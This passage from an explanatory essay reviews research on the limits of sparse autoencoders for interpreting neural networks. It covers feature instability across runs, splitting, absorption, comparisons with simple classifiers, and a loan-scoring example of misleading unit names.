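If the units were the network's real parts, different training runs of the autoencoder should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on one layer of a language model, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the units were shared between runs. Two analysts could therefore explain the same answer from the same model with largely different lists of parts.

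The units also depend on how many the researcher asks for. A larger autoencoder may split one unit into several narrower ones, and the method does not determine when to stop splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues applied a second autoencoder to the units of the first. It broke a unit for "Einstein" into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people.

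*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a less obvious problem. A unit may appear to detect words that begin with S, yet stay inactive for the word "short" because a unit for "short" also represents its first letter. The training penalty on activity encourages this. Suppose the network represents "begins with S" and "short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate units incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single unit that points between them rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore pushes toward the single unit, and an explanation would omit the first letter of "short" even if the model used it.

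Simpler methods sometimes do better as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers to detect known properties from a model's activations on 113 datasets. Classifiers that used autoencoder units had no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations, even with little data or mislabelled examples. That year, a team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

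Defenders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that anyone with labelled examples of a property can train a classifier for it, while an autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody has thought of. This answers the comparison with classifiers well, but it doesn't explain why two runs suggest different properties. That may not matter to someone who only wants ideas to test.

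Researchers have also tried to fix the other faults. Song and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement between training runs when the design fixes the number of active units. Matryoshka autoencoders (Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reduce absorption by requiring a small set of general units to reconstruct the activations without the more specific ones. These results suggest that some of the instability comes from the training method, but they don't show that a network has only one correct set of parts.

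A part can be useful without being unique. The Texas experiment would still be informative if another autoencoder had divided the Texas units differently, because the prediction about "Sacramento" came true. The lack of uniqueness matters more to someone who was refused a loan, because the stated reason for the refusal could change with the random starting point of the autoencoder, which played no part in the decision.

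### Finding a name that fits

Parts that people choose in advance, such as hair or stripes, already have names, but researchers still have to show that the model uses them. If the parts are instead learned from the model's own activations, researchers have to work out what they mean. Better parts therefore remove some of the work of interpretation, but feature scores alone can't show whether a part's name fits.

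To name a unit, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often a language model writes the description, and a test then checks whether it predicts the unit's activity on new text. Passing this test doesn't show that the unit reflects anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting descriptions scored similarly to those for trained models. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness in some heatmaps.

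The examples that activate a unit most can also suggest too narrow a name. Suppose an autoencoder finds a unit in the lender's network for bank transactions that is active for 1,000 of 100,000 customers. An analyst names it "betting" because 48 of the 50 customers who activate it most have paid betting shops. But only 400 of the 1,000 have paid betting shops, and the unit is inactive for another 1,600 customers who have.

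The name is right for 96% of the customers the analyst looked at, but for 40% of those it would be applied to. If the unit lowered all of their scores and the lender gave "payments to betting shops" as the reason, that reason would be false for 600 people. Accurately measuring how much the unit contributed to each score wouldn't reveal the mistake, but checking whether each customer had made any such payments would.
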